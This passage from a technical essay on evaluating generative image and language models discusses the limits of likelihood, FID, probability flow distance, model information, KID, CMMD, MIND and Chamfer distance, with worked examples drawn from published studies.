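The likelihoods also cannot show what caused the break, because they measure how well each model predicts, not what its makers did differently. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) objects that METR's analysis left out the most ordinary explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep slope is partly catching up, and extrapolating it would be unwise.

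The evidence is mixed on how loss relates to the usefulness of what a model writes. Raschka is impressed by how well loss still tracks performance as people perceive it. But Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o one of only 127, although their losses were nearly equal. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, accounts for much of this difference. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes the raw pretrained model and so does not depend on this stage. Reinforcement learning replaces q with another distribution, and OpenAI's curve describes the original q.

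According to Techkoll, neither of the two capability indices that METR examined shows a break matching the one in the loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

### The 1% mixture

Those comparisons leave open whether likelihood and sample quality normally go together and separate only after a second stage of training. Theis and colleagues argue, crediting van den Oord and Dambre, that a single image model can have an excellent likelihood and terrible samples.

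Let g be a very good model of images and let n be noise. Build a third model that uses g once in a hundred times and n otherwise:

q(x) = 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 n(x).

Of every hundred pictures it generates, 99 are static. But the noise component can only add to the probability of a real photograph, so

log q(x) ≥ log g(x) − log 100.

The log-likelihood of any image therefore falls by at most ln 100 = 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits. Spread over the 3,072 values of a thumbnail, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, which most published comparisons would round away. Theis and colleagues note that differences between models on such images can run into thousands of nats.

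This is possible because the magnitude of an image's log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels, while log 100 stays the same. Held-out likelihood depends only on how much probability the model gives to real photographs, not on where it puts the rest. Dividing the probability of every good image by a hundred makes little difference when that probability was already around 2^−7,680. It loses less than 7 bits per photograph, whereas the hypothetical model that neglected only night scenes, 1% of its data, lost 50.

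The second version replaces the noise with stored training images, each perturbed by Gaussian noise too faint to see. Now 99 of every 100 samples look real, but they are copies of training images. Held-out log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that any model can be made to generate realistic samples with little loss of likelihood. Good likelihood therefore does not guarantee realistic samples, and even a model that produces them may only be copying its training data.

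The training score would show that this particular model copies. If the model is a distribution over whole-number pixel values and stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images exactly, it gives each of them a probability of at least 0.99 ÷ 50,000. The negative log-likelihood is then less than 16 bits for the entire image, or about 0.005 bits per dimension, which is far below the held-out score, which stays near that of g. This gap would vanish if the model stored the training images shifted by one pixel, because the originals would no longer receive the extra probability.

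Theis and colleagues did not take their example as a refutation of likelihood. They replied that the mixture may still work very well for other purposes, such as classifying an image or filling in a missing part (inpainting). In these tasks someone hands the model a real image x, and Bayes' rule decides how far to rely on each component. The weight of the good one is

α = σ( ln g(x) − ln n(x) − ln 99 ),

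where σ is the logistic function, which is close to 1 for large positive values. Suppose that g needs 2.5 bits per dimension for the image and uniform noise needs 8. Over 3,072 values that is a difference of 16,896 bits in favor of g, against log₂ 99 = 6.6 bits in favor of the noise. So α is 1 for all practical purposes, and the predictions are those of the good model. The noise dominates only when the model starts from nothing.

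The reply also applies to text. A language model that produced gibberish in 99 of every 100 documents would lose less than 0.0005 nats per token on documents of 10,000 tokens, far too little to show in a curve like OpenAI's. But people usually give a language model a prompt, and a few sentences of ordinary prose would shift almost all the weight to the good component. An image generator that starts from noise has only its text prompt or class label, if any, to shift the weight this way.

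One can fairly object that nobody builds such mixtures. Theis and colleagues mention an earlier study (Gerhard et al., 2013) in which models with higher likelihood produced samples that fooled human observers more often. They were cautious about this result because the study used small image patches and fitted every model by minimizing KL. The correlation may disappear with other training objectives. The mixture shows that one cannot infer sample quality from likelihood alone, but it doesn't show how often this mismatch occurs in real models.

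### What the bits describe

When a real model's likelihood and FID disagree, it is usually because the two measures weight fine detail differently. Fine detail makes up most of the information in a photograph. Shen and colleagues say that likelihood is sensitive to small details and exact pixel values, whereas FID and the Inception Score emphasize coarse patterns and global consistency.

Imagine photographs of a blank gray wall that differ only in sensor grain, with a standard deviation of one gray level out of 256. A model that gets the wall exactly right but gives the grain a standard deviation of two levels pays

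ln 2 + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.318 nats,

or 0.46 bits, per dimension. Hardly anyone would see the difference on a screen. Yet it costs about 200 times as much as producing static 99 times out of a hundred.

Shen and colleagues prove in general that adding noise of small variance s to both the data and the model's images lowers the KL by about s/2 times the Fisher divergence, which is the average squared difference between the two score functions. When the score functions differ greatly, noise too faint to notice can therefore remove a large part of the KL, and that part measured differences between the data and the model that were also too faint to notice.

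*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019) gave many researchers the impression that likelihoods were broken. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow needed about 3.46 bits per dimension for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, although it had never seen any. They attributed this to the house numbers having similar average pixel values but less variation, which places them inside the region where the flow puts its density.

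The identity gives an expected NLL of H(f) + KL(f ‖ q) for foreign data with distribution f. Pictures of house numbers are smooth and simple, so their entropy is low and the sum can be small even if the divergence is large. Consistent with this, Serrà and colleagues (2020) found that flows and similar models give higher likelihoods to images that an ordinary compression program can store in less space. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) traced the effect to flows, which mainly learn how neighboring pixels correlate in any picture and learn much less about what the picture shows.

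A model can assign high density to an image and still almost never generate one like it. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the density is greatest at the center, where all values are zero. Typical samples lie about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, and their log-density is lower by about 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Samples almost never fall near the center because the region around it has so little volume. Evaluators should therefore not use the likelihood of a single image as a measure of its realism. But the house-number result does not discredit comparing two models on the same held-out set, because the data's entropy cancels.

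Likelihood can also mislead when the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. Suppose the data lie exactly on a line in a plane and the model spreads its density around that line with a standard deviation of ε. Each halving of ε doubles the density on the line and lowers the NLL by one bit, without limit, however badly the model distributes its probability along the line. Natural images may be close to this case, since most directions in pixel space lead away from anything that looks like a photograph. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2022) use the term manifold overfitting for when a model concentrates its density on the surface where the data lie but learns the wrong distribution on it. Whole-number pixel values give the NLL a lower bound, because no probability exceeds 1, and adding uniform noise to the pixels does the same for continuous densities.

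### When the two scores rank models differently

In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), Ho, Jain and Abbeel trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with two weightings of the denoising loss. The weighting that follows from the variational bound gave an NLL of at most 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51. A simplified weighting, which puts less weight on the lowest noise levels, gave at most 3.75 bits per dimension and an FID of 3.17. The first model's likelihood bound is better by 0.05 bits per dimension, or about 150 bits per image, which is over 20 times the likelihood penalty of the 1% mixture. Yet the second model has a much better FID and produced better-looking pictures.

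The same paper splits the second model's code length into 1.97 bits per dimension for correcting a final error of about one gray level and 1.78 for everything else in the image. So more than half of the score concerned distortions that people cannot see. Those bits matter for lossless compression, where the first model is the better choice, but not for how the images look. This illustrates the advice by Theis and colleagues to evaluate a model for the application it is meant to serve.

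Likelihood and sample quality still diverge in newer models. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai and colleagues (2024) set a record for likelihood and generated images nearly as good as those of diffusion models, but they used different methods for the two results. To get good images, they trained the flow on images with added Gaussian noise, removed the leftover noise from its samples and applied guidance. Guidance, as Marion and Wu observed, improves the images and worsens the likelihood, so the two measures can diverge even when the trained network stays the same.

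## The case for measuring generalization directly

Zhang and colleagues want to measure generalization directly, through the distance between the model distribution q and the data distribution p, without too much computation. They say that neither a Fréchet distance nor a likelihood bound does this, because FID assumes that the features are Gaussian, and the training and test losses of a diffusion model give only upper bounds on its NLL. Counting the generated images that differ from every training image measures only novelty.

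The theoretical objections to FD and likelihood bounds are weaker than they seem. By Gelbrich's bound, a positive population FD shows that the feature distributions differ, even if they aren't Gaussian. A low upper bound on held-out NLL shows a good fit, although a high one is inconclusive. The case for measuring generalization directly therefore depends on how well that approach works.

### Probability flow distance

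With the exact score function, the probability flow ODE turns a given noise sample into an image that depends only on the data distribution. Two distributions therefore give two maps from noise to images, and Zhang and colleagues compare these maps.

1. Draw a noise image x_T from a Gaussian with a very large standard deviation T.
2. Run the probability flow ODE of p from x_T down to zero noise to get an image Φ_p(x_T). Run the ODE of q from the same x_T to get Φ_q(x_T).
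3. Pass both images through a feature extractor Ψ and take the squared distance between the two vectors.
4. Average over many draws of x_T and take the square root.

The result is the probability flow distance,

PFD(p, q) = ( E‖Ψ(Φ_p(x_T)) − Ψ(Φ_q(x_T))‖² )^½.

For one-dimensional Gaussian data with mean a and standard deviation s, and no feature extractor, the flow turns standardized noise z into a + sz. The squared PFD between this distribution and another Gaussian with mean b and standard deviation t is (a − b)² + (s − t)², which is exactly the Fréchet distance.

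In more than one dimension, the two can differ. Suppose p is a standard Gaussian along a horizontal line in a plane, and q is a standard Gaussian along a line at 45 degrees to it. The best pairing rotates one line onto the other and gives W₂² = 2 − 2 cos 45° ≈ 0.59. The flow instead projects each noise point perpendicularly onto both lines, and the average squared distance between the two projections is 1.

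The flow's pairing can never beat the best one, so PFD is at least W₂. Together with Gelbrich's bound, this gives

FD ≤ W₂² ≤ PFD²

when all three use the same features. A small PFD therefore guarantees that two feature distributions are close, which no Fréchet distance can do. A large PFD does not guarantee that they are far apart.

Zhang and colleagues prove that PFD is a metric: it is zero only when p = q, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality. The proof covers only distances between the images themselves, but they compute PFD from extracted features. They do this because, with at least 32,768 training images, pixel distances hardly distinguished small networks from large ones, although only the large ones had learned the finer detail. PFD therefore depends on the choice of features, as FID does, and misses differences that those features don't capture.

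Sharing the noise makes the estimate efficient. If p and q are identical, the two images agree for every draw and the estimate is exactly zero at any sample size, whereas an estimated FID is usually positive. On Gaussians in five dimensions, with 4,096 samples, the relative error of PFD was about a fifth that of W₂. On mixtures of five Gaussians, the correlation between the two distances was 0.992. Results in five dimensions may not hold in 3,072, however.

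The generalization error is PFD(q, p), the distance from the model to the data distribution. The memorization error is PFD(q, p̂), the distance from the model to the training set. The score function of p̂ has an exact formula, so anyone with the training images can calculate the memorization error. Calculating the generalization error requires the score function of p.

### Students of a known distribution

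Zhang and colleagues replace the unknown p with a trained model, called the teacher, which is a CIFAR-10 network with 55.7 million parameters. They trained student networks of ten sizes, from 0.9 to 55.7 million parameters, on sets of 64 to 65,536 of the teacher's images, and used SSCD features to score each student on 10,000 shared noise images.

With more training images, the generalization error fell and the memorization error rose. The curves for students of different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against N/√P, where N is the number of training images and P the number of parameters. A network with four times the parameters needed about twice as many images to reach the same point on the curves, and the largest student needed about eight times as many as the smallest. Networks of 124 and 296 million parameters followed the same rule on ImageNet, with up to about a million images.

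The ratio alone does not determine generalization error. A transformer had a higher error than a convolutional network of similar size when both were trained on 2,048 to 32,768 images, but a lower error at 65,536 images.

The main evidence against FID comes from comparing existing scores with the generalization error. As the training set grew, FID worsened at around 4,096 images, while the generalization error kept falling. KID and CMMD, which compare features through pairwise similarities and don't assume the features are Gaussian, worsened at the same point, so the Gaussian assumption cannot be the whole cause.

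Zhang and colleagues attribute the setback to image quality. Trained on 4,096 images, the student could no longer copy its training set but had too few examples to generalize well, and its images looked poor. Their colors and layout still resembled those of the images the teacher generated from the same noise, and PFD reflected this similarity.

But a worsening score may be correct if the images were worse. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, found a similar setback with real CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained on 710 of them had an FID of 30.6, and 61% of its output was copies. A network trained on 2,900 made almost no copies, but its new images were less sharp and its FID was 89.2. With all 50,000 photographs, the FID fell to 7.8. They interpret the peak in FID as a real loss of sample quality.

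PFD is only an upper bound on W₂, so it can fall while W₂ rises. A student can learn to map each noise sample to an image closer to the teacher's, which lowers PFD, while the best pairing between the two sets of images gets worse. The experiment therefore shows that PFD and FID disagree, but not which of them follows the true distance.

Neither the training loss nor the test loss fell consistently as the number of training images grew. Only the gap between them tended to narrow, and that gap reflects overfitting rather than quality.

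Over 500 passes through 65,536 images, the largest student's generalization error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Both losses fell throughout, so they also did not show this rise. That would be a serious omission for anyone deciding when to stop training, although a developer who trained until the test loss leveled off would have got past the rise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced SSCD with DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, the rise flattened into a plateau, so its size depends on the features used to measure the error.

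The losses were more useful with smaller training sets. The generalization error of a student trained on 4,096 images was lowest early on, then rose as the student began to memorize. A gap opened between the test and training losses at the same time, and Zhang and colleagues recommend watching this gap as a practical sign of which stage a model has reached.

### What the distance requires

Nobody knows the score function of real photographs, so we cannot calculate the generalization error of an ordinary image model. The experiments instead measure how well one network imitates another. This may be easier than learning from photographs, since teacher and student often have similar architectures and may make the same simplifications.

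Zhang and colleagues give two reasons to think that the results carry over to models trained on real images. First, these models also pass from memorization to generalization, and they generalize early in training before they memorize. This is fair evidence that the general pattern is the same, but not that the errors are the same size. Second, large collections such as LAION-5B already contain many synthetic images, so ordinary training increasingly resembles learning from a teacher. This does not help to calculate PFD, because a collection of photographs mixed with the output of many generators has no known score function either.

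PFD also needs models with a probability flow. A GAN maps noise to images too, but different maps can produce the same distribution. If the noise is rotated before it enters the generator, each noise sample produces a different image, but the distribution of images stays the same because rotated Gaussian noise is still distributed the same way. Comparing the images that the GAN produces from the same noise with and without the rotation would give a large distance between identical distributions. Trained diffusion models have a milder version of this problem. Their networks only approximate a score function, so two of them could in principle generate the same distribution along different paths.

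The theoretical guarantee on sample size is too weak to be useful. For an error of at most γ with probability 1 − η, it requires

M ≥ κ⁴/(2γ⁴) · log(2/η)

noise images, where κ contains the factor exp(LT²/2). Here L limits how fast the score function can change from place to place, and T is a noise level above which the two flows stay close together. If the data have a standard deviation of only 0.1 in some direction, L must be at least 100. With T = 1, κ⁴ then contains a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷.

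The estimate itself is much more precise than this. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with five sets of noise images and found almost no variation once each set contained 10,000. A simpler use of Hoeffding's inequality than the one in their proof explains why. If every feature vector has length 1, no squared distance can exceed 4, so with 10,000 images the estimated squared PFD is within 0.06 of its true value with 95% confidence.

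### Training on two separate halves

Another test of generalization measures how much a model depends on the particular sample it was trained on. It works with real photographs and needs no teacher. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, divided CelebA into non-overlapping subsets, trained a separate denoiser on each, and generated images from both networks with the same noise.

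With up to 100 training faces, each network reproduced faces from its own subset. With 1,000, the networks generated distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled neither subset. Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider this much stronger evidence of generalization than equal losses on training and test images. Networks that copied their training images would be unlikely to generate the same faces, because their training sets have no images in common.

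Later work has found limits to the agreement. For example, *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) also used separate sets of 100,000 CelebA images, but gave the two networks lightly corrupted faces instead of pure noise. The networks' outputs then diverged. The networks had learned the same broad structure but not the same fine detail.

*The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) points out that Kadkhodaie and colleagues gave both networks the same fresh noise at every sampling step, as well as the same starting noise. In its experiments, the agreement came mainly from the noise added in the middle of sampling. The starting noise and the noise added near the end mattered little.

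A deeper limitation is that agreement does not measure bias. A method's expected squared error comes from variance, which is how much its results change from one training set to another, and bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over training sets. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as near-zero variance and say that this definition is "agnostic to model bias".

The two-value example shows that two models fitted to separate halves of the data can agree closely and both be badly wrong. If we draw 10,000 values, each −a or +a with equal probability, split them in half and fit a Gaussian to each half, both fits have a mean within a few hundredths of a of zero and a standard deviation very close to a. The same noise therefore gives nearly the same output from both. Yet 38% of those outputs lie closer to zero, which never occurs in the data, than to either −a or +a.

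Something similar happens with photographs. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained deep networks on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. For comparison they used a linear denoiser that knows only the mean m and covariance C of its training images:

D(y, σ) = m + C(C + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m).

Sampling with this denoiser produces a Gaussian distribution over pixels, which is a poor model of faces. But the linear denoisers from the two sets agreed even more closely than the deep networks did. Their outputs also resembled those of the deep networks, which suggests that much of the deep networks' agreement comes from the two sets having nearly equal means and covariances. When Wang and colleagues divided the images so that the means and covariances differed, the networks agreed much less.

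Agreement therefore rules out strong dependence on the training sample, but both models could still be wrong, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake. To test for such shared errors, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. Their networks performed close to the best denoiser on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines. On other artificial images, which lay on a low-dimensional surface, the networks kept components that the best denoiser would remove. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute these errors to the networks' inductive biases, which a second training sample would not change.

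The student experiments can measure both parts because the teacher gives the right answer for each noise input. Zhang and colleagues split the squared generalization error, averaged over training sets, into squared bias and variance. With 65,536 images, larger students had less bias but more variance, so a medium-sized student had the lowest error, though not with DINOv2 features. They estimated the average output from only two students, which on average adds half of the variance to the estimated squared bias. This may partly explain why larger students appeared to have more bias when training sets were small.

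### Model information

Pai and colleagues express the dependence on the training sample as a single number, called model information. Suppose you train many models, each on its own random sample, then pick one at random and generate an image from it. Model information is how much you learn, on average, from the image about which model made it. It is high when each model copies its own training set, because you can then identify the model from the image, and zero when all the models have the same distribution.

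Let q_i be the distribution of model i, and let q̄ be the average of these distributions over all the models. Then

model information = average of KL(q_i ‖ q̄).

This is normally very hard to estimate for images, but diffusion models make it easier. Pai and colleagues show that the information lost at each noise level is proportional to the average squared difference between one model's score function and that of q̄. They add up these differences over the noise levels, stopping just short of zero noise, where the information is infinite for models that copy.

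For each network size and number of training images, they trained four models, using two to approximate q̄ and two to measure the differences. On Fashion-MNIST, the estimates from four models were on average only 7% higher than those from ten.

On ImageNet, model information stayed high while the models copied, dropped as copying stopped, and then approached a floor. The excess over the floor shrank roughly as 1/N. Larger networks needed more images before they stopped copying, and the number needed grew as P^0.35 on ImageNet, P^0.41 on CIFAR-10 and P^0.49 on a collection of faces. Zhang and colleagues' square-root rule is at the upper end of this range.

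The decomposition behind model information also shows what it leaves out. Writing log(q_i/p) as log(q_i/q̄) + log(q̄/p) and averaging gives

average of KL(q_i ‖ p) = model information + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The left side is the models' average error, but with KL in the opposite direction from the one NLL measures. The last term is the error of the models taken together. It depends on p, so we cannot find it by comparing the models with each other. In the two-value example, model information is close to zero and the last term is infinite.

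True model information is thus a lower bound on the average error, so a large value would prove that the models are wrong. The estimate is not strictly a lower bound, because approximating q̄ with two models tends to make it too high. Even when all four models had trained on the same full dataset, the estimate was 218 nats for the largest ImageNet network. This baseline reflects both random variation between training runs and errors in the estimate.

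The floor also limits the theoretical guarantees. Pai and colleagues prove that if model information is I, the probability of any given kind of output differs between a single model and the average model by at most √(I/2), on average over models. This bound is ten percentage points when I is 0.02 nats, but it exceeds 1 and is uninformative when I is above 2 nats.

The measurements for the largest network show how much can remain after the models have come to agree:

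| Training images | Model information (nats) | Excess over 218 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,098 | 880 | 59.9 |
| 16,000 | 395 | 177 | 46.5 |
| 100,000 | 240 | 22 | 33.3 |
| 250,000 | 221 | 3 | 28.5 |

Pai and colleagues emphasize that the two scores fall together, closely enough to predict FID for network sizes and training sets outside their fit. They predicted an FID of 33.5 for the last row. But the excess falls by a factor of nearly 300 while FID only halves. At 250,000 images, models trained on different samples differ barely more than models trained on the same data, yet their FID is still far above the 5.3 between two sets of real images. Most of the remaining distance is probably error that the models share.

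## Whether comparing only means and covariances misses real differences

Two sets of features with the same mean and covariance have a Fréchet distance of zero, however much they differ in other ways. For example, suppose a single feature follows a standard normal distribution in real images but is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, in generated images. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is 0, even though the generator never produces values near 0, which are the most common in real images.

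The true distance follows from Fréchet's formula for a pairing, which reduces to 2 − 2r when the means are equal and both variances are 1. The best pairing matches every positive value with +1 and every negative value with −1. Its correlation r is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so

W₂² = 2 − 2 · 0.798 ≈ 0.40.

A generator with a normally distributed feature would have to get the mean wrong by 0.64 standard deviations to be as far from the data.

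The distance that FD misses can be larger. If a generator gives the value 0 in 9,999 images out of 10,000 and either −100 or +100 in the remaining one, its variance is still 1 and FD is still 0, but W₂² is about 1.92. W₂² could not exceed 2 here, because pairing at random already gives r = 0. A generator that always gave 0 would have an FD of 1, so a few extreme outputs can hide an almost complete lack of variety.

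In *What FID Hides*, the statistician Hao Chen proves that for any distribution with finite, nonzero covariance, there is a different distribution at Fréchet distance (FD) zero from it. If the original distribution is not Gaussian, one example is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. If it is Gaussian, we can get an example by replacing its component along each principal axis with an independent coin toss that has the same mean and variance.

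*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to match a distribution's mean and covariance with a limited number of points. For each principal axis uᵢ of the covariance, the construction uses two points, m ± √T·uᵢ, each with probability λᵢ/(2T), where m is the mean, λᵢ is the variance along uᵢ and T is the total variance. These points have exactly the right mean and covariance. Inception's 2,048 features require 4,096 points, so a generator that could produce only 4,096 different images could in principle have an FID of zero.

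A larger sample does not help either. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) started with four identical Gaussian clusters on top of one another and moved them apart, shrinking each so that the overall covariance stayed the same. FD remained at zero throughout, as did an estimate of its value for infinitely many samples.

### Images built to exploit the gap

Chen tested whether images can get a low FID without looking like real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise, 64 by 64 pixels in size, and adjusted the pixels step by step until the mean and covariance of the images' Inception features came close to those of a reference sample of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, lower than the 58.6 for a second set of 512 real photographs compared with the same reference.

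That comparison favors the noise. Inception gives each image 2,048 features, but 512 images can vary around their mean in at most 511 directions. Each sample therefore has zero measured variance in the other 1,537 directions. These directions differ from sample to sample, which increases the measured distance between two sets of real photographs from the same source. The effect is much smaller for the noise images because Chen fitted them to the reference sample itself, including its chance features.

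The published numbers don't determine how the noise would score against fresh photographs. The square root of FD obeys the triangle inequality, so the FID of the noise against the second set of photographs could be anything from (√58.6 − √24.7)² ≈ 7 to (√58.6 + √24.7)² ≈ 159. Unrecognizable images can thus have Inception moments close to those of a particular sample, but this doesn't show that they would score better than photographs in an ordinary evaluation with 50,000 images.

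Chen's other tests used only feature vectors, without images. In one, 2,500 vectors formed two clusters, and Chen shifted and stretched them until their mean and covariance equaled those of the reference sample.

| What Chen compared with real data | Size of each set | FID | FID of held-out real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise images, fitted to an ImageNet sample | 512 | 24.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise images, fitted to a CIFAR-10 sample | 512 | 31.1 | 76.0 |
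| Two-peaked vectors with the moments of the reference sample | 2,500 | 0.003 | 19.5 |
| Two-peaked vectors with the moments of real features in general | 2,000 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| The same | 25,000 | 2.00 | 1.99 |

With 2,500 vectors the covariance has full rank, but the third row still compares a sample that reproduces the reference sample's chance variation with one that does not. The last two rows are a fairer test because Chen drew new samples from a two-peaked distribution whose mean and covariance match those of real features in general. FID did not distinguish these samples from real features at either sample size. However, there may be no images that produce these feature vectors.

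Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of a single picture and altered each copy, too slightly for a viewer to notice, so that its features moved toward one of the 4,096 points described above. FID fell to 11.2% of its original value. The attack worked because FID depends on only two moments and because Inception's features can change a great deal when the image hardly changes. Any other score computed on Inception features shares the second weakness.

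### How far real features are from Gaussian

Inception's features are far from Gaussian. They are averages of values that the network cuts off at zero, so many of them cluster near zero. In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021) tested each of the 2,048 features separately on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Every feature failed a test of normality at the 1% level, as did every feature of three other ImageNet classifiers.

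Kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's variance comes from rare, extreme values, shows how far the features depart from a normal distribution. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a fair coin has the lowest possible value, 1. *TREND* (2021) reports a median of 8.5 and an average of 28.6 for Inception features on ImageNet, even after excluding the values cut off at zero. Individual features range from 1.3, which indicates a distribution almost as two-peaked as the coin's, to 592.2.

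Jayasumana and colleagues argue that Inception features should form clusters, because the network's final step is a linear classifier that uses them to separate 1,000 classes, whereas a Gaussian has only one peak. On 30,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the features failed three tests of joint normality. For one test, *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) reports a statistic 19,023 standard deviations from its expected value. Features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, also failed. For video, *Beyond FVD* (2024) applied the same three tests to I3D features of eleven datasets, and all three rejected normality for every dataset.

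None of these studies tested DINOv2, but the argument about clusters also applies to its features, because a linear classifier can use them to sort ImageNet photographs accurately.

It is harder to tell how much this matters for FID. With tens of thousands of images, a test can reject normality because of tiny departures from it, although a kurtosis of 28.6 is not tiny. Fréchet's formula for a single feature is also exact whenever the two distributions have the same shape, so FD may lose nothing when real and generated features are non-Gaussian in the same way. FID misses the error when a generator matches the mean and covariance but gets the shape wrong, and tests on real photographs cannot show how often that happens.

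### What KID and CMMD compare

Some proposed fixes make small changes to FID. Luzi and colleagues fit a mixture of several Gaussians to each set of features instead of one, then find the least movement needed to turn one mixture into the other. This takes about two minutes longer than FID. *Using Skew to Assess the Quality of GAN-generated Image Features* (2023) adds a term for skewness and reports that the result either behaves like FID or agrees better with human perception.

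The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) and CMMD work differently. Both measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts from a kernel, a function k that gives each pair of feature vectors a similarity:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are two real images, and y and y′ are two generated ones. If the two distributions are the same, mixed pairs of real and generated images are on average as similar as pairs of real images or pairs of generated images, so the result is zero.

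KID uses Inception features and the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features. Multiplying this out gives products of up to three features, so KID compares means, covariances and third moments. It does not register anything beyond that. The normal distribution and the coin both have a third moment of zero, and KID between them is therefore zero, although their fourth moments are 3 and 1. Chen's constructions also defeated KID. For the noise images and for the two-peaked vectors with the reference's moments, the KID estimate was slightly below zero, and lower than for held-out photographs. (An unbiased estimate of a quantity close to zero can come out negative.)

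CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, replaces Inception with CLIP and the cubic kernel with a Gaussian one,

k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / 2σ² ), with σ = 10.

A Gaussian kernel includes products of features of every order, so in theory the MMD computed with it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In Jayasumana and colleagues' four-cluster example, the MMD rose steadily as the clusters moved apart, while FD stayed at zero.

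In practice, the sensitivity of MMD with a Gaussian kernel depends on the kernel's width, σ. For the coin and the normal distribution, MMD² is about 0.044 with σ = 1 but only 0.000000007 with σ = 10, because a kernel much wider than the data gives nearly all pairs of points almost the same similarity.

CMMD mostly measures the distance between the mean CLIP vectors of two sets of images. CLIP vectors have length 1, so the squared distance between any two is at most 4, and the kernel always lies between 0.98 and 1. The exponential is almost a straight line over so short a range, so differences in second moments have about a two-hundredth of the weight of differences in means. Two sets with the same mean CLIP vector could not have a CMMD above about 0.1, while Jayasumana and colleagues report values of 0.7 to 1 for text-to-image models. CMMD as they define it is therefore less sensitive to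 covariances in practice than FID is, and its successes probably come more from CLIP than from the kernel. They observed that changing the kernel's width hardly affected the overall trends, as one would expect if differences in the mean decided most of their comparisons.

*M3-Score* (2026) points out that CLIP lacks the specialist knowledge needed to judge the anatomy in medical scans because it was trained on natural images.

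### What MIND, Chamfer distance and ZID compare

Berthet and colleagues' Monge Inception Distance (MIND) returns to optimal transport but avoids the difficulty of solving it in 2,048 dimensions. It projects the real and generated features onto a random direction and sorts both lists of numbers. In one dimension, the best pairing matches the sorted values in order, smallest with smallest, so the average squared difference between the sorted lists is the exact W₂² along that direction. MIND averages this over up to 1,000 directions and multiplies by about 6,000 to put the score on the same scale as FID.

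This compares the whole shape of the distributions along each direction. For the single feature above it gives the full 0.40 before scaling, and over all directions it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. But it can still be close to zero when they differ greatly. Projecting onto a random direction in a high-dimensional space gives a weighted sum of all the features, and a weighted sum of many independent features is almost normal whatever the distribution of each one. Suppose the real data had 2,048 independent standard normal features and the generated data had 2,048 independent coin tosses. W₂² would be 2,048 × 0.40, or about 830, but MIND would be about 0.0005, even after scaling.

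The attack with 4,096 copies of one picture reduced MIND to 31.1% of its original score, an MMD with a Gaussian kernel to 12.2%, and FID to 11.2%. MIND was therefore less affected than the other two, but it still fell by more than two thirds.

*The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single distance with two averages, which together make up its Chamfer distance. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. In the coin example, with plenty of samples, fidelity would be 0 because the data contain values very close to −1 and +1. Coverage would be 0.54 because many real values lie far from both. A developer can use the two values to see what is wrong with the generator, which isn't possible with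 any of the symmetric scores.

Chamfer distance, however, hardly depends on how often each kind of image occurs. Vashist and colleagues compared 50,000 real ImageNet images with a reference set of real images, then changed how often each class occurred. As the share of images from 100 of the 1,000 classes rose from 10% to 90%, FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, while Chamfer-Coverage rose only from 10.09 to 11.14 and Chamfer-Fidelity from 11.21 to 11.23. With unlimited samples, neither Chamfer measure would change, because every kind of image would still be present. A model that almost always generates dogs and only occasionally generates everything else would have a very bad FID but could have an excellent Chamfer distance.

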